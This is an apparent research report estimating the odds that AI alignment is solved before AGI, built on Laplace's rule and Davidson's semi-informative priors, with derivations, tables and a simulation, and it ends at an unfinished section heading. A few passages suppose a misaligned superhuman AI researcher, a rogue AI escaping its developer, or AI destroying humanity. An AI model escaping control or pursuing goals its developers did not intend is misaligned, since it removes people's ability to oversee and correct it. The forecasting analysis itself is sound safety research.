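# Will AI alignment be solved before AGI arrives? Estimating the odds from elapsed-time priors

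## The question and the forecasting tools it uses

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human at no greater cost. AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers intend. Researchers are working on both, and many hope to solve alignment before anyone builds AGI. The order could matter a great deal, because a developer with AGI but no alignment method would not know what a system as capable as its own staff would do when unsupervised. Some mistakes with such a system might be impossible to undo.

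In practice alignment may come in degrees. To put a date on it, we count alignment as solved once a method exists that would make AGI reliably pursue what its developers intend. The question is how likely this is to happen before AGI arrives.

Nobody knows when alignment will be solved or when AGI will arrive. The philosopher Toby Ord writes in *Broad Timelines* that people are unsure when AI will begin to transform the world, and should be, because the evidence is too thin to settle it. In such cases, forecasters can use an elapsed-time prior, which is a probability distribution over when something will first happen, based mainly on how long people have tried without success. If mathematicians have failed to prove a conjecture for sixty years, that is some reason to doubt that a proof will come next month, but a much weaker reason to think that one will never come. An elapsed-time prior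 turns that intuition into numbers. With one such prior for alignment and another for AGI, a short formula gives the chance that alignment comes first.

### Hazard rates

The hazard rate of an event is the chance that it happens in a given year if it has not happened before then. A water pump with a constant hazard rate of 10% a year has a 90% chance of lasting one year, an 81% chance of lasting two (0.9 × 0.9) and a 48% chance of lasting seven. On the day the pump is installed, the chance that it will fail during its third year is 8.1%, because it could fail before then. If it is still running at the start of the third year, that chance rises to 10%.

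Nobody knows the hazard rate of an unsolved research problem. Suppose a problem is equally likely to be easy, with a hazard rate of 20% a year, or hard, with a rate of 1%. The chance of a solution in the first year is the average, 10.5%. An easy problem has an 11% chance of remaining unsolved for ten years, while a hard one has a 90% chance. So if ten years pass without a solution, the probability that the problem is easy drops from 50% to about 11%, and the chance of a solution in the next year drops to about 3%.

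The problem's true hazard rate stayed the same over those ten years, and only the estimate of it fell. Elapsed-time priors work the same way, but with a continuous range of possible rates instead of two.

### Laplace's rule of succession

The oldest version comes from the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, who discussed it in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (1814). He asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow, given that it has risen on every one of the past n days. He assumed that the sun has the same unknown probability p of rising each day, and that before the first observation every value of p from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The probability of another sunrise is then (n + 1)/(n + 2). Taking recorded history as 5,000 years, or 1,826,213 days, he put the odds on tomorrow's sunrise at 1,826,214 to one. The rule is for someone who knows only the count of days, and Laplace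 added that the odds are far better for anyone who understands what makes the sun rise.

Eric Neyman, in *An elegant proof of Laplace's rule of succession* (2020), derives the formula without calculus:

1. Drop n + 2 points at random on a circle. Pick one of them at random and label it Z, pick another and label it P, and colour the part of the circle that runs clockwise from Z to P. The coloured share is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, so it can stand for p.
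2. Treat each of the other n points as a trial, which succeeds if the point lies in the coloured part.
3. The n + 2 points cut the circle into n + 2 arcs. If every trial succeeded, the coloured part consists of n + 1 of these arcs. If every trial failed, it is a single arc.
4. Drop one more point. The arcs differ in length in any one drawing, but averaged over all possible drawings the new point is equally likely to land in each of them.

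The chance that the next trial succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2) after n successes in a row and 1/(n + 2) after n failures in a row. Adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record and taking the fraction of successes gives the same numbers.

Tom Davidson, in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021), applied the rule to AGI. He wrote the report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, which has since changed its name to Coefficient Giving. He started the count in 1956, the year of the Dartmouth workshop that most people regard as the beginning of AI research. By 2020 there had been 64 years of failure, so the chance of AGI in the next year was 1/66, or about 1.5%. Each further failure lowers the estimate slightly, and the chance of 16 failures in a row is

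65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81 = 65/81 ≈ 80%.

That leaves a 20% chance of AGI by 2036. (Davidson prints the product with one factor too many, ending at 81/82, which gives the same rounded answer.)

### Where Laplace's rule goes wrong

Davidson presented this 20% to criticise it. In 1956, with no failures yet on record, n was zero, so the formula would have put the chance of AGI at 50% within a year and 91% within ten years. People already knew in 1956 that ambitious research projects almost never succeed in their first year. The excess optimism also inflates the 2036 figure, which falls when the 1956 figure is corrected.

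The other fault is that the answer depends on the length of a trial. With trials of two years instead of one, the chance of AGI in the first decade falls from 91% to 83%. With trials of one month, it rises to 99%. *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Jaime Sevilla and Ege Erdil, 2022), written for the research group Epoch AI, illustrates the problem with two seismologists. Each has ten years of records showing no earthquake and wants to estimate the chance of another quiet decade. The first treats the decade as a single trial and gets 2/3. The second counts ten yearly trials and gets 11/21, or 52%. They disagree because, without realizing it, they assumed different chances of a quiet decade before looking at any records, 1/2 for the first and 1/11 for the second.

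Both faults come from assuming that every value of p is equally likely. That assumption gives the first trial a 50% chance of success, whether a trial lasts a month or a decade.

### The semi-informative prior

Davidson's repair is to let the forecaster choose the chance of success on the first trial, using common sense and the record of comparable projects. He calls the result a semi-informative prior. It has four inputs:

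- the start date, from which failures begin to count (1956 in the calculation above);
- the trial, meaning the unit of effort, such as a calendar year;
- the first-trial probability, which is the chance of success on the first trial, before anyone has seen a failure;
- the number of virtual successes, which fixes how fast continued failure lowers the estimated chance of success.

Laplace's rule is the special case with a first-trial probability of 1/2 and one virtual success.

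The formula follows from the idea of imaginary observations. Write the first-trial probability as 1/N and the number of virtual successes as v. The forecaster starts as if v successes had already turned up in vN observations, which is a success rate of 1/N. After n real failures the rate is v/(vN + n). Dividing top and bottom by v gives

E(p) = 1/(N + n/v).

E(p), the expected value of p, is the estimated hazard rate for the coming year. With N = 2, v = 1 and n = 64, it is 1/66, as before.

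Suppose a forecaster starts with an estimate of 1/100 per year and then sees 100 years of failure. The estimate falls to 1/200 with one virtual success, 1/110 with ten, and 1/1100 with a tenth of one. Davidson rejects the last two results on intuitive grounds. If the true rate were 1/100, a run of 100 failures would have a chance of about 37%, which is surprising enough to justify more than a slight cut but not nearly enough to justify an elevenfold one. He prefers to use between 0.5 and 1 virtual successes, and mostly uses 1.

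Failures also lower the estimate less when the first-trial probability is low. Davidson's example is a traveller who has had ten dry days in an unfamiliar country. If the traveller began by giving rain a 1/2 chance each day, the estimate drops to 1/12, but from a starting estimate of 1/50 it drops only to 1/60, because someone expecting a dry country would have predicted ten dry days.

### The survival curve

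With one virtual success, the entire forecast depends on a single number. After n failures the chance of failing again next year is (N + n − 1)/(N + n). For the year after that it is (N + n)/(N + n + 1), and so on. When these fractions are multiplied together, each denominator cancels the numerator that follows it. Over t years only the first numerator and the last denominator remain:

chance of no success in t more years = c/(c + t), where c = N + n − 1.

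For Laplace's rule in 2020, c is 2 + 64 − 1 = 65. The chance of no AGI in 16 years is therefore 65/81, or about 80%, which leaves the same 20% chance of AGI as before.

Setting t equal to c gives a probability of exactly 1/2, so c is the median wait in years. The forecast is very spread out, with a 10% chance that the event happens within c/9 years and a 10% chance that it takes more than 9c years. With c = 65, those points are about 7 years and 585 years away. The average wait is infinite because the probability of very long delays shrinks too slowly as the delay grows, so the median is the figure to quote.

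N and n affect the forecast only through their sum. Davidson compares a forecaster who started at 1/10 and has seen ten failures with one who started at 1/20 and has seen none. Both have a scale of 19, so their forecasts will match from then on. Changing the date when a field began therefore has the same effect as changing the estimate of how hard its problem looked at the outset. If the first-trial probability is low, the start date hardly matters. With a probability of 1/300, moving the start of AI research from 1956 back to 1945 changes Davidson's estimate for 2036 from 4.2% to 4.1%.

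To keep the length of a trial from affecting the forecast on this curve, Davidson suggests choosing the first-trial probability so that success has a fixed chance over a fixed period. For example, a 10% chance over the first 20 years requires a starting scale of 180 if trials are counted in years, or 2,160 if they are counted in months. The chance of success in the first 50 years is then 22% with either unit (50/230 in years, 600/2,760 in months).

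Under the Lindy rule of thumb, a cruder relative of this curve, something that has lasted a certain time will probably last about as long again. *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024), a paper on how long detectable traces of alien technology might persist, states the rule as an equation in which the expected remaining lifetime is a constant multiple of the present age, and shows that lifetimes must then follow a power law. Ord (2023), in *The Lindy Effect*, proves that the pattern can arise even when the hazard rate is constant or rising, provided that the size of the rate is uncertain. The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott offered a similar formula for predicting how long almost anything will last from its age alone. The physicist Carlton Caves, in *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*, objected that Gott applied it regardless of what else anyone knew about the thing.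 Laplace made the same caveat about the sunrise, and it applies to every elapsed-time prior.

Sevilla and Erdil's time-invariant rule is also close to Davidson's curve. After T years without a success, they put the chance of none in the next t years at 1/(1 + t/T). This is c/(c + t) with c equal to T, and Laplace's rule approaches it as the trials get shorter. The rule depends only on the ratio of t to T, so the unit of time makes no difference. Applied to AGI in 2020, it again gives a 20% chance by 2036. Sevilla and Erdil warn that their rule is still too optimistic when there is good reason to expect a long wait and the record of failure is short. They recommend a semi-informative prior in those cases, so the choice of rule matters most for young fields.

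### What Davidson concluded about AGI

The first-trial probability affects the result more than any other input and is also the hardest to estimate. Davidson looked at four groups of comparable cases.

| Comparison | Suggested first-trial probability | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field set out to build | Above 1/3000; conservative guess 1/300, optimistic guess 1/50 | 11 past successes, with a median time of 75 years |
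| Transformative technologies that scientists were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100 | A higher figure would predict too many breakthroughs at once |
| Developments that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 | An assumed two such events in history |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | The yearly rate at which mathematicians resolve them |

He gave the most weight to the ambitious technologies. The conjectures had the best data, but he doubted that proving a theorem is much like building AGI. He considered all four arguments weak and thought a reasonable person could differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more. He settled on a first-trial probability between 1/1000 and 1/100, with 1/300 as his central estimate. Counting in calendar years from 1956, these give scales of 1,063, 163 and 363. The chance of AGI by 2036 is then 1.5% at the low end, 8.9% at the high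 end and 4.2% in the middle. Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022), an illustrated guide to the report, mistakenly gives 4% as the first-trial probability.

Davidson then tried other definitions of a trial. If a trial is a 1% increase in the total research effort so far, his central estimate for 2036 doubles to 8%. If it is a 1% increase in the computation used to train the largest systems, the estimate reaches 15%, partly because he also gave weight to a later start date. Both quantities were growing quickly, so the years to 2036 would contain a disproportionately large number of trials. He averaged these approaches, reserved some probability for AGI being impossible, and reduced the weight of any version that had given AGI a high probability of arriving before 2020. His final estimate was an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%,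 and a 20% chance by 2100.

One objection to the basic model is that it makes the first year the most promising, even though research accumulates and AGI was surely less likely in 1957 than in 1970. Davidson tested this by supposing that AGI requires several independent achievements, each with its own semi-informative prior. He kept the chance of success in the first 100 years the same as before. The estimate for 2036 rose from 4.2% to 5.4% with two achievements and to 6.9% with 100, because probability moved from the earliest years to later ones. This result depends on not knowing how many of the achievements are already complete. Knowing that several were still missing might lower the estimate.

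The calculation weakens one common argument from 2021, that decades of failure showed AGI to be remote. Within Davidson's framework, the 64 failures alone could not justify a forecast much below 5% for 2036. A forecast that low had to rest mainly on a belief that AGI had looked like a project of hundreds or thousands of years before work on it started.

The method's larger weakness, which Davidson acknowledged, is that it leaves out all evidence about how close researchers are to AGI. He thought this made his near-term figures too high, since the AI systems of the day were plainly far short of AGI. Benja Fallenstein and Alex Mennen had already limited their forecast in a similar way in a working paper for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies AI safety. According to MIRI's *New Paper*, they used a long-tailed distribution to forecast when people would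 have a clear idea of how much work remained before AGI, rather than when AGI would arrive. Counting years of failure is most useful before people have that clear idea. AI has advanced so far since 2021 that current forecasts are a much better guide to when AGI will arrive than the number of years since Dartmouth.

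## Defining the two events and setting a prior for each

An elapsed-time prior needs an event with a date, but people disagree about what would count as AGI arriving or as someone solving alignment. Some definitions determine the order of the two events without any calculation.

### The AI milestone that ends the time available

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, has named several milestones on the way to AI far beyond human ability. The definitions below come from its *AI Futures Model* (2025), from *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) and from *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026).

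| Milestone | Definition |
|---|---|
| Automated coder | The leading AI company would sooner lose its human programmers than its AI coding tools |
| Superhuman AI researcher | A company would choose AI researchers alone over the world's best human researchers without AI |
| Top-expert-dominating AI | AI outperforms the top human experts at virtually all tasks |
| Superintelligence | AI is much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks |

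AGI only has to match a human at no greater cost, so it probably arrives somewhat before top-expert-dominating AI.

The deadline for solving alignment may be earlier than AGI. Lifland and colleagues argue that AI companies are not on course to align a superhuman AI researcher, and that using a misaligned one to build better AI would put humanity in an extremely bad position. If they are right, an alignment method developed after AI research is automated but before AGI may come too late.

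There is also a case for a later one. People might be able to contain a system about as capable as a person, and it could help with the remaining research. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* (2025), calls AI systems of roughly this kind a key source of hope, because they could help people make more capable systems safe. How much they could do depends partly on how long they have before superintelligence arrives. *AI safety and timelines*, an essay from the forecasting site Metaculus, gives the site's median forecast as of April 2022 as less than six months between the first AGI and superintelligence. By late October 2025 the Metaculus median was 32.8 months, counted from a "weak" form of AGI, with a range from about 9 months to 11 years.

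AGI lies between these two deadlines, and it is the milestone most people have in mind when they ask whether alignment will come in time. Its drawback is that some people think it is already here. After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, announced that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that he personally agreed. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man gave a definition and that researchers have no generally accepted test. Musser writes in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* that AI met some older definitions of AGI several years ago but still lacks abilities that others require.

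On the loosest definitions, AGI arrived before alignment was solved. This report uses a more demanding definition, which covers virtually every cognitive task. OpenAI reported uneven results for Astra, with 97.6% on the hardest tier of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath but 41.4% on another test, AutomationBench. Such scores cannot establish whether Astra meets this definition without human scores on the same tests. The calculations below assume that AGI had not arrived by the end of 2026.

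### What counts as a solution

"Solved" could mean that someone has a correct theory of how to align AGI, that researchers have turned the theory into a method and tested it, or that the leading developer is using the method. Years could separate these stages. Suppose that the theory appears in 2030, the tested method in 2034, and the leading developer adopts it in 2036. Suppose also that AI takes over AI research in 2032, AGI arrives in 2035 and superintelligence in 2038. Whether alignment came in time then depends on the pair of definitions:

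| | Before automated research (2032)? | Before AGI (2035)? | Before superintelligence (2038)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory (2030) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tested method (2034) | No | Yes | Yes |
| Method in use (2036) | No | No | Yes |

All nine answers describe the same history. Two forecasters could agree on every date in it and still give opposite answers.

Some pairs of definitions make the comparison meaningless. Carlsmith's definition of a solution requires that people avoid losing control to AI, gain access to the main benefits of superintelligence, build superintelligent agents, and become able to use those agents' main beneficial abilities safely. This definition suits his purpose of planning for superintelligence, but nobody can satisfy it until superintelligence exists. If the deadline is the arrival of AGI, the chance of success is zero by definition, however well the research goes.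 The opposite mistake is to count a method that works on today's chatbots as a solution and to set the deadline at superintelligence. Success would then be nearly certain, but it would provide little evidence about whether anyone could control a superintelligence.

To avoid both mistakes, the solution has to apply to the kind of system whose arrival sets the deadline. The definition of alignment used here therefore requires a method that works on AGI. Before AGI exists, researchers can test such a method only on weaker systems, so they may not know whether they have succeeded.

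Metaculus has a similar question about whether anyone will solve the "control problem" before the first AGI. It counts a solution that arrives between AGI and superintelligence as a failure, so the deadline is AGI, as it is here. But the control problem also includes ways of restricting what an AI can do, whatever its goals, so a developer could solve it with a very secure container and no alignment method.

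The definition used here also doesn't require anyone to adopt the method. Carlsmith lists several ways a developer who has solved the problem could still fail to prevent a disaster. A rogue AI might already have escaped, the developer might have too little power compared with more reckless rivals, or the solution might not work at the pace competition demands. The chance that a method exists before AGI is therefore higher than the chance that the developers of AGI use one.

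### Is there an event to wait for?

Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, has questioned whether "solving the alignment problem" is a clear way to describe the goal. He compares it to asking whether engineers will solve the "rocket alignment problem" before they launch the first rocket to the Moon, when the important question, in his view, is whether the rocket gets there. He also doubts that the outcome depends entirely on the first AGI, and suggests that a better question might be what share of the resources under AI control ends up serving human purposes.

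Alignment research may progress the way rocketry does, where engineers improve the guidance, engines and heat shield piece by piece and no single day separates an unsolved problem from a solved one. If so, the date being forecast would be impossible to identify, even afterwards.

But engineers do decide when a rocket is safe enough to launch. They can estimate the chance that a design will reach the Moon and require that chance to pass a threshold, such as 99%. A forecaster can likewise ask when a method will first exist that would give AGI at least a 99% chance of pursuing what its developers intend. Gradual progress can still cross that threshold on a particular date, even if nobody notices at the time. The word "reliably" in the definition refers to a threshold of this kind.

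The threshold is a matter of choice. Carlsmith describes several standards stricter than the one he adopts. A method might have to keep working for the most capable AI anyone could ever build, burden a careful developer so little that they could keep up with an extremely careless one, or prevent a loss of control permanently. Adopting any of these standards would move the date of a solution later.

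An elapsed-time prior does not automatically account for such differences. Davidson admits that his method has this weakness for AGI, because the judgments behind the first-trial probability are too vague to reflect a slightly easier or harder definition. A forecaster who raises the threshold from 90% to 99% has to decide how far to lower the first-trial probability, with very little evidence to go on.

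Shlegeris is still right that the order of the two events does not determine the outcome. The first AGI could turn out to be safe by luck, even if nobody had a reliable method for making it safe. Developers might also restrict AGI to a few uses, or decide not to build it. The race probability, meaning the probability that alignment is solved before AGI arrives, is therefore different from the probability that things go well.

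### Years without safe retries

An elapsed-time prior assumes that people will succeed if they keep trying for long enough. *How long would it take to solve the ASI alignment problem?*, an article on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, disputes this for superintelligence (ASI). It argues that humanity would probably solve the problem with a hundred years and unlimited retries, but would very likely settle on a wrong answer even with three hundred years if it had no chance to see what happens when an AI becomes radically smarter.

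The article's example is the old belief that the Sun goes round the Earth. Most scholars held it for many centuries, until Galileo saw through his telescope that Jupiter had moons. The mistake did not kill them, so there was time to correct it. With superintelligence, the observation that refutes a mistaken theory might be the AI destroying humanity, which would leave nobody to work out a better one.

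On a survival curve with a scale of 27 years, the figure that Laplace's rule gives for alignment below, the chance that researchers find an apparent solution within 300 years is 300/327, or 92%. If only one apparent solution in five were correct, and researchers stopped looking once they had accepted one, their chance of having a correct solution by then would be a fifth of 92%, or about 18%. It could never exceed 20%, however long they continued. With safe retries, a wrong answer would delay them by some years, after which they would resume the search.

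The figure of one in five is only an illustration, and the article gives no estimate of its own. Its argument is strongest for superintelligence, because developers who could contain a misaligned AGI could learn from the failure and try again. They can already learn from failures in weaker systems, although nobody knows how many of those lessons will still hold for AGI. The calculations here put no ceiling on the chance of eventual success, so they are too optimistic to the extent that the article is right. Davidson did include a ceiling in his AGI forecast, giving 10% of the initial weight in his central estimate to AGI being impossible.

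The lack of retries also affects what forecasters can infer from past years. A comment on the forum post *ai risk microdynamics survey* argues that alignment research goes much faster once researchers can experiment on AI systems and try difficult problems more than once. For most of the field's history, they had no systems remotely like AGI to experiment on. A year of theoretical work in 2003 was therefore a much weaker test of how hard alignment is than a year of experiments in 2026, yet the basic model counts each as one failure.

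Davidson faced a similar problem when he considered the objection that people have tried to automate their work since 5000 BC. Counting every year equally would have added nearly 7,000 failures. He instead weighted each year by population, economic growth or technological progress, which reduced the years before 1956 to between 139 and 220 trials. Nobody has an equally good measure of progress in alignment research, so a simpler remedy is to start counting later and see how much the result changes.

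### Inputs for a calculation in 2026

Each forecast depends only on its scale, c = N + n − 1, which is also the median wait in years. The scale is c_S for alignment and c_A for AGI.

The count for AGI starts in 1956, as before, which gives 70 years of failure by 2026. For alignment it starts in 2000, the year in which MIRI began work under an earlier name, and gives 26 years. Under Laplace's rule N is 2, so

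c_A = 2 + 70 − 1 = 71 and c_S = 2 + 26 − 1 = 27.

With Davidson's central first-trial probability of 1/300 for both,

c_A = 300 + 70 − 1 = 369 and c_S = 300 + 26 − 1 = 325.

The start date for alignment is an assumption. Davidson's test is that failures before the start date should be very weak evidence about the chance of success after it. By that standard 2000 may be too early, because very few people worked on alignment then. A reasonable alternative is 2014, when the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* brought the problem to a much larger audience. The table shows the scales for both dates, with AGI for comparison.

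| First-trial probability | c_S, counting from 2000 | c_S, counting from 2014 | c_A, counting from 1956 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace's rule) | 27 | 13 | 71 |
| 1/100 | 125 | 111 | 169 |
| 1/300 | 325 | 311 | 369 |
| 1/1000 | 1,025 | 1,011 | 1,069 |

The later start always reduces c_S by 14 years. Under Laplace's rule, this halves the median wait, but with a first-trial probability of 1/1000 it shortens the wait by little more than 1%.

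The top row also shows why Laplace's rule is a poor guide to a young field. Alignment has a much shorter expected wait than AGI in that row only because people have failed at it for fewer years. If the count began in 2025, c_S would be 2, and the rule would give alignment a 50% chance of being solved by 2028. AGI's prior also depends on its start date. Davidson considered starting its count in 2000, roughly when a computer with processing power comparable to the brain's first became affordable. That would make c_A 27, the same as c_S.

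Using a first-trial probability of 1/300 for both problems removes most of this effect. It assumes that alignment looked as hard at the outset as AGI did, which little evidence supports. Davidson bases the 1/300 figure mainly on the record of serious scientific fields, and for much of the time since 2000 alignment hardly had a field. Someone who thinks alignment is more like a hard mathematical conjecture might prefer his figure of 1/170 for those, which makes c_S 195. Someone who thinks it is much harder than building AGI might choose 1/1000. Moving from 1/100 to 1/1000 raises c_S by 900 years, so the choice of start date matters very little by comparison. Keeping the two probabilities equal at least avoids building in a guess about which problem is harder, and it leaves the odds of alignment coming first close to even.

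Switching to monthly trials barely changes these scales. Laplace's rule gives alignment a scale of 313 months, or 26 years instead of 27. A first-trial probability of 1/300 a year becomes 1/3,589 a month, which leaves c_S at 325 years. Using 1/300 a month instead would wrongly give 51 years.

Counting research effort instead of time makes a larger difference. In one version of his model, Davidson assumed that a typical field's research workforce grows by 4.3% a year, the average for American research from 1930 to 2014, and that AI's was growing by 11%. Each calendar year of AI research then counts for about two and a half typical years. This reduces the starting scale from 299 years to about 120 but leaves the 70 elapsed years unchanged, because the past and the future speed up by the same factor. c_A therefore falls from 369 to about 190. If alignment research had grown at the same rate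 as AI research since 2000, c_S would fall from 325 to about 146.

Its actual growth rate is hard to establish. The Metaculus essay reports 560 AI safety papers for the year to January 2022, and forecasters expected the annual number to at least double in the five years from 2021. But the essay warns against mistaking the number of papers for progress, and some safety researchers don't publish their work. Calendar years are a cruder unit, but using them doesn't require guessing how fast either field has grown.

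## Calculating the odds when the two processes are independent

If the dates of solving alignment and reaching AGI are independent, a scale for each is enough to work out which is likely to come first. Independence means that knowing one date would not help a forecaster predict the other. The dates probably aren't independent, since the same money and discoveries help both fields, but assuming they are is the easiest place to start.

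### Two known hazard rates

Suppose that everyone knows both hazard rates and that neither ever changes. Alignment has a rate of s per year and AGI a rate of g. In any short stretch of time, the chances of the two events are in the ratio s to g. This includes the stretch in which the race ends, so

race probability = s/(s + g).

If the hazard rate is 2% for solving alignment and 3% for AGI arriving, the probability that alignment is solved first is 2/(2 + 3), or 40%. *Unit Shiha Distribution and its Applications to Engineering and Medical Data* (2026), a paper on reliability statistics, gives the same ratio for two exponential variables, which are waiting times with constant hazard rates.

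Another way to get this answer is to consider every possible date for AGI. The chance that AGI arrives around time t is proportional to g e^(−gt), and the chance that someone has solved alignment by then is 1 − e^(−st). Multiplying the two and adding up over all future dates gives

∫ (1 − e^(−st)) g e^(−gt) dt = 1 − g/(s + g) = s/(s + g).

This route is longer, but it still works when the hazard rates are uncertain.

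The chance that alignment comes first and is solved within the next h years is s/(s + g) multiplied by the chance that at least one of the two events happens in that time. *Estimating conditional Mann-Whitney effects using pseudo-observation-based regression* (2026) derives an equivalent formula for medical studies that stop after a fixed period. With rates of 2% for alignment and 3% for AGI, there is a 39.3% chance that at least one event happens within ten years, made up of a 15.7% chance that alignment comes first and a 23.6% chance that AGI does. Alignment's share of the total is 40% for any h because the ratio of the two rates is constant.

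### Two uncertain hazard rates

With elapsed-time priors, the ratio of the two hazard rates changes over time. Under Laplace's rule, the estimated hazard rate in 2026 is 1/28 for alignment and 1/72 for AGI. Putting these into s/(s + g) gives 72%, which is too high because the formula assumes a constant ratio. Alignment's estimate falls proportionally faster because each year of failure adds a larger fraction to its shorter record. If both fields failed for another 44 years, the estimates would fall to 1/72 and 1/116, and the same formula would give 62%.

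The solution curve, F_S(t), is the probability that alignment has been solved within t years from now. It equals one minus the survival curve, or t/(c_S + t). The race probability is the average height of this curve over all the dates on which AGI might arrive:

1. The chance per year that AGI arrives around time t is the speed at which its survival curve is falling, c_A/(c_A + t)². Davidson gives the same expression as an approximation for large numbers of trials.
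2. The race probability is therefore ∫ t/(c_S + t) × c_A/(c_A + t)² dt, taken from t = 0 to infinity.
3. Let r = c_A/c_S, and measure time in multiples of c_S, so that t = c_S x. The integral becomes ∫ x/(1 + x) × r/(r + x)² dx.
4. It is easier to find the chance that AGI comes first, which has 1/(1 + x) in place of x/(1 + x). To integrate it, use the identity 1/[(1 + x)(r + x)²] = [1/(1 + x) − 1/(r + x)]/(r − 1)² − 1/[(r − 1)(r + x)²].
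5. From zero to infinity, the difference 1/(1 + x) − 1/(r + x) integrates to ln r, and 1/(r + x)² integrates to 1/r. The chance that AGI comes first is therefore r ln r/(r − 1)² − 1/(r − 1).
6. Subtracting this from 1 gives

race probability = r(r − 1 − ln r)/(r − 1)².

If r is exactly 1, the formula becomes 0/0, but the two forecasts are then identical, so the probability is 1/2. Only the ratio of the scales matters. Alignment has a 61% chance of coming first if AGI's scale is twice alignment's, 83% if it is ten times alignment's, and 96% if it is a hundred times.

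Tu, Li and colleagues (2025) use the same formula in *Unified and Simple Sample Size Calculations for Individual or Cluster Randomized Trials* to calculate how many patients a medical trial needs. In that setting, the formula gives the chance that a random patient in one group scores lower than a random patient in the other. It applies when the groups have proportional odds, meaning that the odds of scoring below a cut-off differ between the groups by the same factor at every cut-off. Alignment and AGI meet this condition because the odds that alignment has been solved within t years are t to c_S and the odds that AGI has arrived are t to c_A, so alignment's odds are r times AGI's at every date.

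Statisticians call the probability that one random quantity is below another stress-strength reliability, because engineers use it to find the chance that the stress on a part stays below its strength. Here, alignment's date is the stress and AGI's date is the strength. Mahmoud, El-Sagheer and colleagues (2016), in *Bayesian estimation of P[Y < X] Based on Record Values*, study this probability for Lomax distributions, also known as Pareto type II, which include the survival curve c/(c + t) as a simple case. They mention an older result that Lomax distributions describe, in the limit, the remaining lifetime of something very old. Their formula is for two quantities with the same scale and different shapes, whereas the distributions for alignment and AGI have the same shape and different scales. Gupta and Peng (2009), in *Estimating reliability in proportional odds ratio models*, treat the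 proportional-odds family, which includes the distributions used here.

A simulation gives the same answer without any calculus. Setting the survival curve equal to a random number u between 0 and 1, and solving for t, gives a random date t = c(1/u − 1). In Python, with the scales from Laplace's rule:

```python
import numpy as np
rng = np.random.default_rng(0)
align = 27 * (1 / rng.random(1_000_000) - 1)
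agi   = 71 * (1 / rng.random(1_000_000) - 1)
first = align < agi
print(first.mean())             # about 0.66
print(first[agi < 10].mean())   # about 0.14
```

The first number printed is the race probability. The second is the chance that alignment came first in the simulated histories where AGI arrived within ten years.

### Results for alignment and AGI

Under Laplace's rule, c_S is 27 and c_A is 71, so r is 2.63 and ln r is 0.967. The race probability is 2.63 × (1.63 − 0.967)/1.63², or 66%. With a first-trial probability of 1/300 for both problems, c_S is 325, c_A is 369, r is 1.135, and the race probability is 52%. Using half a virtual success instead of one, which Davidson also considers reasonable, changes the two race probabilities to 62% and 53%.

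The two problems may not have looked equally hard at the outset, so the table gives the race probability for different pairs of first-trial probabilities from Davidson's preferred range.

| First-trial probability for alignment | AGI at 1/100 | AGI at 1/300 | AGI at 1/1000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/100 | 55% | 67% | 81% |
| 1/300 | 39% | 52% | 69% |
| 1/1000 | 23% | 34% | 51% |

A forecaster who thinks alignment looked ten times as hard as AGI can get a probability of 23%, and one who thinks the reverse can get 81%. Most of this gap comes from their opinions about which problem is harder, since the figures would be 17% and 83% if both fields had started this year with no failures on record. The elapsed time moves the result only slightly towards 50%.

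### Why the younger field is favoured

When both problems have the same first-trial probability, alignment is always more likely to be solved first, because the only difference left is that people have failed at alignment for 26 years and at AGI for 70. It seems odd that a shorter record should improve a field's odds.

In a large archive of research problems, some easy and some hard, with hazard rates distributed as Laplace's rule assumes, one in 27 problems would remain unsolved after 26 years and one in 71 after 70 years. The problems left at 70 years would be harder on average because researchers would have solved more of the easy ones. If we picked one problem at random from those unsolved for exactly 26 years and another from those unsolved for exactly 70, the younger one would be solved first 66% of the time. If alignment and AGI were two random problems from this archive, 66% would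 be a fair estimate of the chance that alignment is solved first.

Half of the problems in the archive are solved in their first year, but very few real research problems resemble them. We can see how much this matters by changing the date from which we count alignment's failures.

| Alignment's failures count from | Laplace's rule | 1/300 for both |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 66% | 52% |
| 2014 | 76% | 53% |
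| 2025 | 92% | 53% |

If the count starts in 2025, Laplace's rule gives alignment a 92% chance of being solved before AGI, based on a single year of failure. A forecaster could get the same result for any long-standing problem by renaming it and restarting the count. Davidson makes a similar criticism using a building that has stood for one month. Laplace's rule suggests that it will stand for about another month, although anyone who knows about buildings would expect it to last far longer.

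The large advantage under Laplace's rule is therefore a defect caused by the 50% first-trial probability. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, the advantage of two or three percentage points is reasonable but too small to matter. It disappears if alignment's first-trial probability is 1/344 instead of 1/300, and nobody can judge the difficulty of a research problem that precisely.

Being the younger field can also be a disadvantage. If each problem requires two independent achievements, each with a first-trial probability of 1/100, the chance of success in the first 100 years stays at about 25%, as in Davidson's single-step model at 1/300. The chance of success in the next year is then 0.28% for alignment and 0.35% for AGI. AGI is ahead for now because the older field has had more time to complete one of the two achievements, even if nobody can tell whether it has. In the single-step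 model, alignment is ahead, at 0.31% to AGI's 0.27%. Most large research problems probably need more than one advance, which is another reason to give little weight to alignment's lead in that model.

### If one of the problems is impossible

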